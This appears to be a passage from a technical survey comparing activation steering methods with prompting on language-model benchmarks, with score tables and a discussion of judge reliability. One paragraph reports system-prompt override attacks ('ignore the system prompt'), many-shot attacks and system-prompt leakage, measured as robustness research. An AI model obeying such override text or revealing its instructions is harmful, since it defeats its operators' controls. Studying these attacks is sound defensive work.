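| Method | 2B, seen concepts | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | – | 0.892 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
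| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on this benchmark. Its lead is large on the 2B model but only 0.022 on unseen concepts in the 9B model. The smaller lead could easily be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for FLAS's score on the 2B model extends about 0.046 to either side. FLAS also needs many training concepts. On the 2B model, it overtook prompting only when trained on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 of them.

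Yang and colleagues found that FLAS on the 2B model raised the rating for concept presence by 1.06 with English prompts, but by only 0.47 on average with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. ReFT-r1 and SSV were almost as effective in those languages as in English. Yang and colleagues also counted a wider range of side effects, and no activation-editing method put more of the concept into the text than prompting did without also doing more damage.

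Neither HyperSteer's best version nor FLAS uses a fixed direction for each concept. ReFT-r1's vector for steering toward coffee can also detect coffee, but FLAS has no single coffee vector that could do this. The version of HyperSteer that uses only a concept's description does produce one vector per concept, but it scores far lower than the version that also uses activations. Among these methods, better steering meant losing the readable dictionary, because the designers dropped detection from the training and then from the method itself.

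### A model with the dictionary built in

All of these methods work on an already trained model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced an 8-billion-parameter language model that learned a dictionary during training. The model is a concept bottleneck model, meaning that a layer of human-readable concepts sits between the network and its output. It is also a diffusion model, so it fills in masked tokens a block at a time.

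Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the layer works. It splits the last activation h into three parts:

h = Σ k_i·K_i + û + ε

K_i is the learned direction for the i-th of 33,732 named concepts, and k_i, between 0 and 1, is how strongly that concept is present. The second part, û, is a similar sum over about 100,000 concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. The unembedding matrix is linear, so every token's score splits exactly into contributions from each concept and the remainder. If the coffee direction has a dot product of 4 with the unembedding column for "espresso" and coffee's k is 0.5, coffee contributes 2 to the score for "espresso".

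Guide Labs had a language model tag millions of passages, merged the tags into the list of concepts, and trained a smaller model to label over a trillion tokens. Each label applies to a whole passage, so training needs the probability that the concept appears in at least one token:

P = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

For three tokens with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. On passages the labelling model hadn't trained on, a judging model gave the labels an average of only 2.94 out of 5 for relevance. Even so, Guide Labs reports that Steerling detects its named concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2 per cent.

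The word "bottleneck" is a little misleading, because nothing forces information through the concepts. ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original activation. Guide Labs encourages the model to use the concepts by randomly dropping parts of ε during training. In the final model, concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the contributions to token scores, but that figure combines the named concepts with the discovered ones. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, also from Guide Labs, presents 50 of the discovered concepts. Discovered concepts help with the gaps in a fixed list but, like SAE features, need labels afterwards. The exact split also covers only the last step, so how the earlier layers arrive at a value for coffee is as hard to explain as in any other transformer.

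Building the directions into the output wasn't enough to make them good for steering. After the main training run, Guide Labs tested 72 random concepts by adding their directions to the activations. Steering scored higher than prompting on concept presence (1.07 to 0.91 out of 2) but much lower on text quality (0.97 to 1.59). Less frequent concepts did worse, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributes this to the absence of added directions during training. It then tried short training phases that added a concept's direction and rewarded the model for registering and expressing the concept. Across two otherwise identical runs, these phases raised the harmonic mean of the two ratings from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly by improving text quality, and had little effect on ordinary benchmarks.

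Guide Labs says that the concept layer lowers performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. It bases this on small models trained with and without the layer at four levels of compute. In those tests, models with the layer improved faster as compute increased. Guide Labs suspects this is an artefact, because the full list of concepts holds back the smallest models: the layer makes up about 89 per cent of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 per cent of Steerling. If so, the fitted curves don't reliably predict how much performance large models lose.

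Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which Guide Labs says used 2 to 16 times as much computing, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent. Steerling's score is respectable, but the other models also differ from it in data and design. Measuring directly how much the concept layer lowers performance would require an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without that layer.

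## Steering by prompt

Prompting can target any concept that can be put into words. It needs no training, labelled examples or access to the model's weights, so it works through any interface that accepts text.

Benchmark prompts are usually more elaborate than "mention coffee". Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept, with instructions to bring in the concept even where it seemed out of context and, optionally, examples. They placed this prompt before each test instruction. They scored only one response per instruction because a prompt has no steering strength to tune, whereas for each vector they could choose among 14 strengths.

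### From general intent to exact wording

How much prompts outperform other steering methods depends on how precise the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduced the SteerEval benchmark to test this. It covers three domains (language features, sentiment and personality), each with three levels of detail. At the first level, the aim might be to express enthusiasm. The second level specifies the manner, such as celebratory emphasis, and the third specifies exact wording, such as the word "hooray".

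Each level of each domain has eight concepts, and each concept has 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing. Every question comes with two answers, one with the concept and one without, worded as similarly as possible. Xu and colleagues had the questions rewritten so that they wouldn't hint at the concept. GPT-4.1-mini rated responses from 0 to 4 for concept, instruction following and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. On a sample of 432 responses, GPT-4.1-mini's concept ratings agreed well with human ones (a rank correlation of 0.86).

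They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are the averages over the three domains for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | General intent | Manner | Exact wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

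Xu and colleagues give somewhat lower averages for the vectors in their text. From the first level to the third, difference in means falls from 2.76 to 0.07 and RePS from 2.94 to 1.72. Those averages include a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, where prompts clearly led at every level.

On Gemma, the vectors did about as well as prompts at the level of general intent. Across the three models and three main domains, the better of the two vectors beat the plain prompt in seven of nine cases. It beat the better of the two prompts in only two, both in language features, and tied in one. On Gemma, difference in means scored higher than the plain prompt on concept (3.02 against 2.66) but lower on instruction following (3.50 against 3.87). Bas and Novak had found something similar on Llama 3.1 8B, where steering matched prompting on broad personality traits but fell far behind on specific people.

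On concepts that require exact wording, difference in means did hardly better than no steering. For 18 of the 24 concepts at this level, the best strength found was 1, the lowest value that Xu and colleagues list for any concept. Higher strengths often damaged the text without producing the required words. One possible reason is that a word like "hooray" may occur only once in an answer, so averaging over many tokens dilutes whatever is distinctive about it. RePS, which is trained on the model's output, did much better, so the problem seems to be partly in how difference in means computes its direction. Xu and colleagues didn't test lenses, which have a ready-made direction for every token and might have done well at this level.

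### What a prompt does to activations

A prompt also changes activations, and researchers can measure the change. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model answer questions with a steering prompt, then ran the same answers through the model again without it. For each token i of the answer, they computed

Δ_i = h_i(with prompt) − h_i(without prompt)

If Δ_i were the same for every token, the prompt would be equivalent to an ordinary steering vector at that layer. This would require all the changes to have the same direction and length. But when a prompt asked Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the length of the change varied from close to zero at some tokens to large at others. The change tended to be large at sentence boundaries and at what Heyman and Vandeputte call branching points, where the answer could become more or less sycophantic.

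Attention helps explain the unevenness. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from the current token and those before it. The weights depend partly on the current token's activation, so the same prompt can strongly influence one token and barely affect the next. A fixed steering vector has the same strength at every token, including those in the middle of a word or set phrase, where the next token is largely predictable.

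Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when an edit could have the same effect on attention as a prompt. For example, suppose values are single numbers, and a head gives weight 4 to an earlier token with value 1 and weight 1 to the last token of the request, with value 2. Its output is (4 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 5 = 1.2. Adding a prompt token with weight 3 and value 6 raises the output to (4 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 8 = 3. Without the prompt token, an edit that gives the last token weight 4 and value 5 produces the same output, (4 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 8 = 3.

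They proved that such an edit exists under fairly mild conditions, but only for one layer at a time and with the other activations held fixed. The edit also has to be computed for a particular prompt and text. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the match generally got worse with longer prompts or more edited tokens.

The result suggested that steering might not need to continue throughout the answer. Zhu and Zhu added ordinary steering vectors only at the last token of the request, or at that token and the next four. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token. In one example, they steered a single token of a request for instructions to make a synthetic opioid, and the model wrote "Sorry" and refused without further steering. The effect could also last through long reasoning and change the format of the final answer. Zhu and Zhu did not establish whether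 the effect persists through the altered activations or through the first few words of the answer, which the model reads as it continues.

### Turning a prompt into an edit

If uneven strength is what makes prompts effective, a vector with uneven strength should do better. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this with what they call Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models. A PSR model calculates a separate strength for each token from the token's own activation:

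x′ = x + α·ReLU(x·w + b)·v

Here v is the direction of the push, while w and b determine how strong it is at each token. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), w = (1, 0), b = −1 and α = 2. A token with activation (3, 1) has a strength of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, so the edit adds (2.4, 3.2). For a token with activation (0.5, 2), x·w + b is −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the edit leaves the activation unchanged. ReFT-r1 uses one vector both to detect a concept and to push towards it, but here w and v can differ. The vector w works like a probe for tokens where a push is useful, whether or not the concept is already present there.

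For personality traits, training starts with answers that the model wrote under a steering prompt. A judging model discards those that are incoherent or don't show the trait. The PSR model then processes the remaining answers without the prompt. Training adjusts w, b and v either to bring the activations close to those the prompt produced or to make the answers more probable. The edit can apply to one layer or every layer.

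Heyman and Vandeputte tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They tuned each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as prompted ones, then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Apart from difference in means, the edits in this table were trained to match the prompted activations:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
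|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When the edit applied to one layer, varying its strength by token added 9 to 25 points. Steering at all layers helped the fixed vectors more, adding 35 to 41 points, and varying the strength then made little consistent difference. Heyman and Vandeputte found that later layers partly correct the effect of a fixed vector, so that it comes to resemble a prompt's. These results suggest that prompts do well at least as much because they act throughout the network as because their effect varies by token.

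The results on Wu and colleagues' benchmark are similar. The all-layer PSR model scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on the 9B model, beating prompting by 0.14 and 0.045. On the 2B model, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction than prompted ones. When the 9B model was steered at a single layer, a fixed vector and a PSR model trained in the same way scored almost the same (0.903 and 0.900).

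Prompting was harder to match on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing in a certain format. Prompting did better than the all-layer PSR model on three of the four language models tested. On Gemma 2 9B, its accuracy was 85.7 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for PSR. Some of the instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which an edit along one direction can't convey. When Heyman and Vandeputte left those out, PSR did better than prompting on three of the four language models.

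Combining a prompt with a one-layer PSR model worked best. It raised accuracy to between 83 and 93 per cent on all four models, with some loss of coherence. PSR isn't a full substitute for prompting, because in these two tests of traits and formats it could only learn from prompts that had already worked.

### What prompting lacks

Explaining how a successful prompt works requires a separate analysis, as in the work on PSR. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the all-layer PSR model closely reproduced the prompt's effect on activations. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to the prompted ones than those produced by paraphrases of the prompt. One direction per layer, with a strength that varies by token, therefore seems to describe that prompt's effect well. For several IFEval instructions, training barely reduced the error, which suggests that their effects are more complicated.

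Prompts also have no reliable equivalent of steering strength. A model asked for a little more formality may not respond in proportion. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared prompts with numerical settings, such as "formality: 2/7", to contextual steering, which has an adjustable coefficient. A judging model rated the results on the same seven-point scale. If the text followed the setting perfectly, each step up would raise the rating by 1. For anger, each step raised it by 0.17 with prompts and 0.81 with the coefficient. For tenseness, the figures were 0.10 and 0.99. The coefficient raised the rating more per step than prompts did on 30 of 35 attributes.

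In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 participants gave more than 7,000 ratings of text generated with activation steering. For five of the six emotions tested, they perceived stronger emotion as steering strength increased.

Later text can also override a prompt, as Wu, Yu and colleagues found when users told models to ignore the system prompt. The prompt's suppression score was 0.43 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.28 on the 27B model, while RePS vectors resisted the attack much better on both. The researchers argue that models that follow instructions better also follow the attacker's instructions better. Moving the system prompt after the user's message lowered the prompt's scores further, to 0.17 and 0.14.

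The prompt's position had a different effect in another attack, which fills the context with many examples of the forbidden behaviour. On the 12B model, a system prompt placed after the user's message resisted this attack about as well as the steering vector, and both did much better than a system prompt placed before the message. However, the model tended to reveal the contents of a system prompt placed after the message.

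### Is prompting a fair baseline?

One objection to these comparisons is that they favor prompts, because developers have trained the models to follow instructions. A prompt draws on all of that training, while a difference-in-means vector draws on perhaps a hundred pairs of examples. The usual test, to answer a question while mentioning some concept, is also the kind of request that instruction training prepares a model for.

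If this explains prompting's lead, the lead should shrink when a request goes against the model's habits, and there is some evidence that it does. Zhu and Zhu asked models to solve mathematics problems and give the final answer either in a box, using a standard typesetting command, or in plain text. Prompting worked well for boxed answers, but steering was better at producing plain ones. They suggest that the models may be in the habit of boxing answers, which the plain-text prompt has to overcome. Developers also try to train models not to hallucinate, and Bas and Novak's steering vector for hallucination raised the trait's rating by over 60 points more than a prompt did. But conflict with training can't be the whole explanation, because steering also did better than prompting at getting models to refuse harmful requests, which developers train them to do.

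The vectors also have advantages, because they learn from dozens of examples of each concept and usually get a strength chosen for that concept. When Xu and colleagues added three of the training examples to the prompts, prompting's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.24 on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 2.90 to 3.35 on Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly changed on Gemma. Prompting's lead on Qwen and Llama might well grow if both methods got the same examples and the same amount of tuning.

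On Gemma 3 27B, the preference loss in RePS closed only about an eighth of the gap between steering vectors and prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggested that vectors lagged behind because their training ignored the preferences that developers use to train chat models, but this explains little of prompting's lead on that model.

Whether prompting is a fair baseline for steering vectors depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants a chat model to mention coffee can just ask, because the model has already been trained to follow instructions. A vector that does worse than a prompt therefore has little to offer them unless it is harder to override or easier to adjust. The prompt's score is mostly irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether a direction represents coffee, because a correctly labelled direction can still steer less well than a prompt. Random vectors are a better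 control for that question. Comparing prompts and vectors on the same model before and after instruction training would show more directly how much of the prompts' advantage comes from that training.

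## How the methods score on the same tests

Three benchmarks each compare several of these methods on the same models and prompts. In all three, prompting does best at tasks that a short instruction can fully describe, such as mentioning a topic or avoiding commas. The ranking of the other methods varies between benchmarks, partly because the benchmarks measure success differently.

### Ten topics in thirty tokens

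Bhalla and colleagues gave each model 210 texts to continue, on subjects such as travel, poetry and science. They chose open-ended texts because a question with one right answer, such as an integral, leaves no room for an unrelated topic. The model then wrote 30 tokens while a method pushed it towards one of the ten topics. The revised version covers GPT2-small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b, which are all small and now dated.

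Stronger interventions get the word into the text more often, up to a point, but also make the text less coherent. It is therefore more useful to compare success rates among outputs whose coherence stays within one point of normal. The logit lens succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 per cent, while SAEs, probes and steering vectors did much worse. Prompting did better than all of these methods but fell short of 100 per cent, partly because 30 tokens weren't always enough for the model to reach the topic.

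The success check favors the lenses because it searches for the word "coffee", and a lens edit raises the score of the token "coffee" at every step. Some of the lenses' lead over the other methods must come from this.

SAEs were also at a disadvantage because Bhalla and colleagues replaced each activation with the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error. Even without an edit, this error was 0.38 of the activation's length on Gemma2-2b and 1.64 on GPT2-small. Replacing the activation with zeros would give an error of 1, so the GPT2-small figure suggests that something was wrong with that SAE or with how they used it. On Gemma2-2b, however, the logit lens had a larger error (0.52) and still did better than the SAE.

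For each topic, Bhalla and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the changes that different methods made to the activations. The two lenses' edits pointed in very similar directions. So did those of probes and steering vectors, which had learned from the same sentences, and SAE edits were somewhat similar to theirs. But the lens edits were nearly at right angles to those of the other three methods, even when all of them succeeded. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would be too, so the lens's direction for coffee may have had no more in common with the probe's than a random one.

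Bhalla and colleagues suspect that lens directions mostly relate to the next token, while the other methods' directions relate more to the preceding text. Whatever the reason for the difference, two almost unrelated directions can both make a model write about coffee.

They also tried three harder targets on Gemma2-2b and Llama3-8b: religious references, gendered language and French. For the first two, they used the logit lens to make ten hand-picked tokens more likely at once, such as "Christ", "Allah" and "holy". Prompting generally did best, especially for French, and no other method was consistent across targets and models. The logit lens produced some of the more natural text, including a passage in which a nature lover takes pictures of "God's beautiful creation". Another method produced text asking whether the reader knew that the piano is "actually a Christian Muslim". They used keywords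 to judge whether text was religious or gendered, which again suits a method that makes particular words more likely.

### Detection and steering side by side

Wu and colleagues scored methods on both detection and steering. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 144 labelled training examples per concept, half of them positive. These are the averages over the four settings:

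| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Overall steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

For detection, "prompt" means asking a language model whether a text contains the concept. LoRA has no detection score because it changes the model's weights and doesn't produce a direction that can be used to detect the concept.

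Detection scores are a poor guide to steering scores here. Difference in means, the probe and ReFT-r1 are within 0.004 of each other on detection, but their steering scores range from 0.098 to 0.543. Across the seven methods with both scores, the rank correlation is only 0.29, which could easily be chance with so few methods.

The two SAE rows are the most informative comparison. Choosing features with labelled examples, and not by their published labels, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the SAE's weakness as a detector came from its labels. The steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157, a difference too small to mean anything. A feature that detects the concept almost as well as a probe does was no better for steering than the badly labelled one. (Later work got much higher steering scores from SAEs by choosing or labelling features differently.)

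The design probably puts SAEs at a disadvantage, even though every concept on the list is the label of an SAE feature, because those labels can be wrong. Suppose a feature labelled "coffee" really responds to beans. The supervised methods are unaffected because they learn from texts about coffee, but the SAE has to steer towards coffee with a feature for beans. The first SAE row therefore tests an SAE together with its automatic labels. This is what a user would get from a public collection, but it doesn't show the best that SAEs can do.

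The supervised methods may have another advantage, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the positive examples they learned from and judged the steered answers. A method that learns to write like GPT-4o-mini might get higher ratings for that alone, though nobody seems to have measured how much this matters.

The ranking was mostly the same in the retest by Yang and colleagues, which used cleaner data and one steering strength per method instead of one per concept. With English prompts on Gemma 2 2B, LoRA raised the rating for concept presence by 1.08, prompting by 0.96, ReFT-r1 by 0.68 and difference in means by 0.31. The linear probe and both kinds of SAE steering raised the overall score by less than 0.1. LoRA beat prompting on concept presence, but it lowered the rating for relevance to the instruction by 0.30, compared with 0.11 for prompting. The main change in the ranking was that the supervised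 steering vector no longer came last.

### Format rules, tools and mathematics

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on tasks closer to what people want from models and agents than mentioning a random concept in every answer. It compared eight baselines on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B: the unsteered model, a prompt, difference in means, two forms of PCA, a linear probe, an SAE feature (on Gemma only) and inference-time intervention (ITI). ITI trains a probe on every attention head, picks the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, and shifts only those heads' outputs.

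One group of tasks has five format rules: write in lower case, use one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, and end with exactly "Hope this helps!". To compute the directions, Cai and colleagues took 100 questions with and without a rule added, and recorded the activations just before the answer would start. At test time, the steered models saw only the question, while the prompted model also saw the rule. A program checked whether the answer obeyed the rule. Qwen3-8B then judged whether the answer was coherent and dealt with the question. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed both checks, averaged over the five rules:

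| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt | 95.6 | 90.9 | 89.9 |
| Difference in means | 38.0 | 26.4 | 33.4 |
| PCA on all activations | 38.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| PCA on pair differences | 38.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 |
| Linear probe | 39.3 | 28.0 | 30.3 |
| SAE feature | – | – | 19.2 |
| ITI | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Prompting's lead of more than 50 points is, if anything, an underestimate, because Cai and colleagues chose the layer and strength of every internal method for each rule on the same 200 questions they scored it on. They did no such tuning for the prompt. However, the task suits prompting very well, because each rule is already a short instruction.

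Scores also differed widely between rules, which the averages don't show. Steering worked best for the lower-case rule, which applies to every word of an answer. Every internal method scored 0 per cent on every model for the rule requiring answers to end with "Hope this helps!" Constant steering seems poorly suited to a rule that requires particular words once, in a particular place. Earlier results on the SteerEval benchmark were similar for difference in means on concepts that require exact wording.

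Prompting's lead was less consistent on the other tasks. In this table, each cell shows the percentage for no steering, then for the prompt, then for the best internal method:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision about a tool | 32.0 / 40.5 / 42.0 | 25.7 / 41.0 / 29.2 | 38.7 / 65.7 / 46.3 |
| First decision and follow-up call | 13.0 / 24.5 / 18.3 | 2.0 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 20.5 / 45.3 / 26.5 |
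| Whole conversation with tools | 8.3 / 9.5 / 10.5 | 3.0 / 4.7 / 7.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH500) | 81.4 / 79.3 / 84.3 | 48.6 / 52.1 / 51.8 | 50.4 / 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Judging whether a command is safe | 37.2 / 46.9 / 48.3 | 34.7 / 51.1 / 46.1 | 33.8 / 48.9 / 51.1 |

In the tool tasks, the model has to call a tool, ask for missing information, or explain that it has no suitable tool. When a user asks it to adjust the volume without naming a level, for example, it should ask for one. The follow-up then supplies the level, and the model has to call the tool. On Qwen, PCA got slightly more first decisions right than the prompt did, but it got both the first decision and the follow-up call right in fewer cases.

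For whole conversations, the best internal method did better than prompting on all three models. In a test of 600 conversations, it led by 6 conversations on Qwen, 14 on Llama and 1 on Gemma. Because it was chosen as the best of five or six methods after the results were in, the leads on Qwen and Gemma are very weak evidence that it is better than prompting.

The results in mathematics are also fragile, although here Cai and colleagues did choose the layer and strength on separate problems. The best internal method solved 2 to 9 more of the 280 test problems than the unsteered model. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, PCA on pair differences raised Qwen's score from 3 to 8 out of 30 but lowered Llama's from 2 to 1.

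The study also compared ways to make models reason more briefly. Prompts shortened the reasoning by 30 to 42 per cent and lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. On Qwen and Gemma, no internal method shortened it by more than about 3 per cent. On Llama, the linear probe shortened it by 23 per cent, but accuracy fell from 50.6 to 33.8 per cent.

No method did as well on the safety task as a rule that always answers "safe", even though the scores look like a success for steering. The task is to judge, from the record of an agent working at a command line, whether the agent's next command is safe. Human experts had labelled 187 of the 288 commands in Qwen's test set as safe, so always answering "safe" would be right 65 per cent of the time. For Llama and Gemma, it would be right 75 and 86 per cent of the time. No method got above 52 per cent on any model. The published scores imply that unsteered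 Qwen wrongly flagged 181 of the 187 safe commands, and that the best internal method reduced this to 149. Steering made Qwen a little less prone to call everything unsafe, but Qwen was still poor at telling safe commands from unsafe ones.

These results support only the top of Wu and colleagues' ranking, and only for tasks with explicit rules. In their benchmark, difference in means scored more than twice as high as the linear probe, but on the format rules the two were within about 3 points on every model. The SAE feature did worse than both on the format rules, but on Gemma it made better first decisions about tools than any other internal method. Cai and colleagues didn't test lenses, ReFT-r1 or any of the newer trained methods that beat prompting on the earlier benchmark.

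### Adding a concept, removing one, and the choice of model

All three benchmarks mostly test whether a method can make a model add something. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) also tested removal. It used prompts, fine-tuning with LoRA and three kinds of activation steering to add 60 concepts, such as colours, and to reduce toxic language. Prompts and fine-tuning were better at adding concepts, but steering was better at reducing toxicity. A benchmark of removal might therefore rank the methods differently.

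They also ran each method on four models before and after instruction training. Activation steering was far less effective on the instruction-tuned versions. This bears on whether prompting is a fair baseline, because it suggests that instruction training widens prompting's lead by making models both more responsive to prompts and less responsive to steering. Wu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results may understate how well steering works on models without that training.

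### What judging models get wrong

Most of these scores depend on a language model's ratings, which are fairly reliable on whether a concept is present. Macocco and colleagues had OLMo2-32B rate text with three questions like those of Wu and colleagues, then rated about 1,200 of the outputs themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Agreement between the model and the human raters, measured by a weighted kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.78 for concept presence, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction following. On 30 examples that all the human raters scored, their average agreement with one another was 0.82.

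The low figure for instruction following came mostly from the judge's leniency, as it gave 2 in 176 cases where the human rater gave 1. For example, the model was told to explain a belief but instead defined the word "belief", and the judge scored this as a full answer. If such an answer also has ratings of 2 for concept and fluency, the leniency raises its overall score from 1.5 to 2. This probably favours steering in the comparison, because steered answers stray from the request more often than prompted ones.

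Fluency is harder to judge than topic or sentiment, for people as well as for models. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of steering in diffusion language models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human raters 97 per cent of the time on topic and 99 per cent on sentiment, but only 73 per cent on fluency. The two human raters agreed with each other on fluency only 66 per cent of the time. The raters saw Claude's answers and marked whether they agreed, which may have inflated the agreement.

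The problem can be worse on text summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judging models with experts on 320 summaries. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and negative when raters disagree systematically. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5, so the judges tended to prefer summaries that the experts rated lower. One possible cause is that the judges were instructed to look for text without formatting problems, but all the summaries were in lower case. Untrained human raters did about as badly as Gemma 3, with an alpha of −0.39.

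These results don't carry over directly to steering, where bad text is often so repetitive that it is easy to recognize. Bhalla and colleagues asked people to rate 100 outputs from each model without knowing the judge's ratings. The correlation between human and judge ratings of coherence ranged from 0.71 for GPT2-small to 0.94 for Llama3-8b. The judge also gave lower ratings to text in which a rule-based grammar checker found more errors. This agreement shows that a judge can distinguish incoherent text from readable text, but it is weaker evidence that a judge can detect small differences between two readable answers.

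Another worry, which *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, is that in steering research one model often both generates text and evaluates it, as GPT-4o-mini did for Wu and colleagues. *MetaSteer* compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with a human's and found moderately strong agreement (an intraclass correlation of about 0.70), but used only one person and 50 outputs. Cai and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to judge answers from three models, including itself. This matters less for the format rules, because a program decided whether each answer obeyed the rule before Qwen saw it.

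Judging errors are unlikely to explain the large gaps between methods. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 people rated the quality of a model's analogies without knowing how each was produced. Prompted text averaged 3.80, steered text 3.16 and literal text 1.32, and the judging model ranked them in the same order. Yang and colleagues cite a human check on judges like the one Wu and colleagues used, in which the judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, compared with 0.57 between the people themselves. Individual ratings are unreliable at that level of agreement, but averages over 500 concepts can still separate ReFT-r1 at 0.543 from difference in means at 0.239. They can't settle a difference of a few hundredths, particularly between methods whose answers differ in style.

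Some easily computed measures can serve as a check on the judge. Macocco and colleagues found that the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, followed fluency ratings fairly closely. A text that consists of "coffee" repeated thirty times has a ratio of 1/30, or about 0.03. Perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns a text a higher probability, is a poor substitute. After twenty repetitions of "coffee", the model assigns a high probability to another one, so very bad text can get a very good perplexity. Bhalla and colleagues dropped the measure from their main results for this reason.

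### A good detector is not yet a faithful explanation

The AUROC column measures how well each method detects a concept, not how well it explains the model. Wu and colleagues got 0.914 with a word-counting classifier and 0.929 by asking another language model, though neither method looks at how Gemma represents coffee. The probe, which scored 0.940, does read Gemma's activations, but Gemma may not use the probe's direction when it writes.

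The ITI results of Cai and colleagues are an extreme case of high probe accuracy without successful steering. On Qwen, probes on 650 of the 1,152 attention heads perfectly separated questions with the "Hope this helps!" rule from questions without it, yet shifting the 48 chosen heads never produced a correct answer. Only the positive questions contained the words of the rule, so a probe could separate the two sets by detecting those words. The validation set had just 40 examples, which left hundreds of heads tied for first place and made the choice among them arbitrary. ITI's poor score may therefore reflect how it chose heads more than a general limit on steering through them. Still, judged by probe accuracy alone, hundreds of heads would have seemed to represent the rule.

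The overall steering score doesn't measure explanation fidelity either, because a fluent answer about coffee that ignores the user's question scores 0 even though the label was right. The concept presence rating comes closer, provided the text stays readable and random pushes of the same size don't have the same effect. Bhalla and colleagues' intervention success rate is closer still, but it counts only exact words.

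By that measure, the lenses score higher than SAEs, probes and plain steering vectors. The evidence that they are more faithful than a supervised dictionary is much weaker. Bhalla and colleagues could test ReFT-r1 on only one model, Gemma2-2b, because no dictionaries were available for the others. There, ReFT-r1 was the only method the lenses didn't beat when edits were the same size, even though the check was based on the very words that the lenses promote.

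## Why a direction that detects a concept may fail to control it

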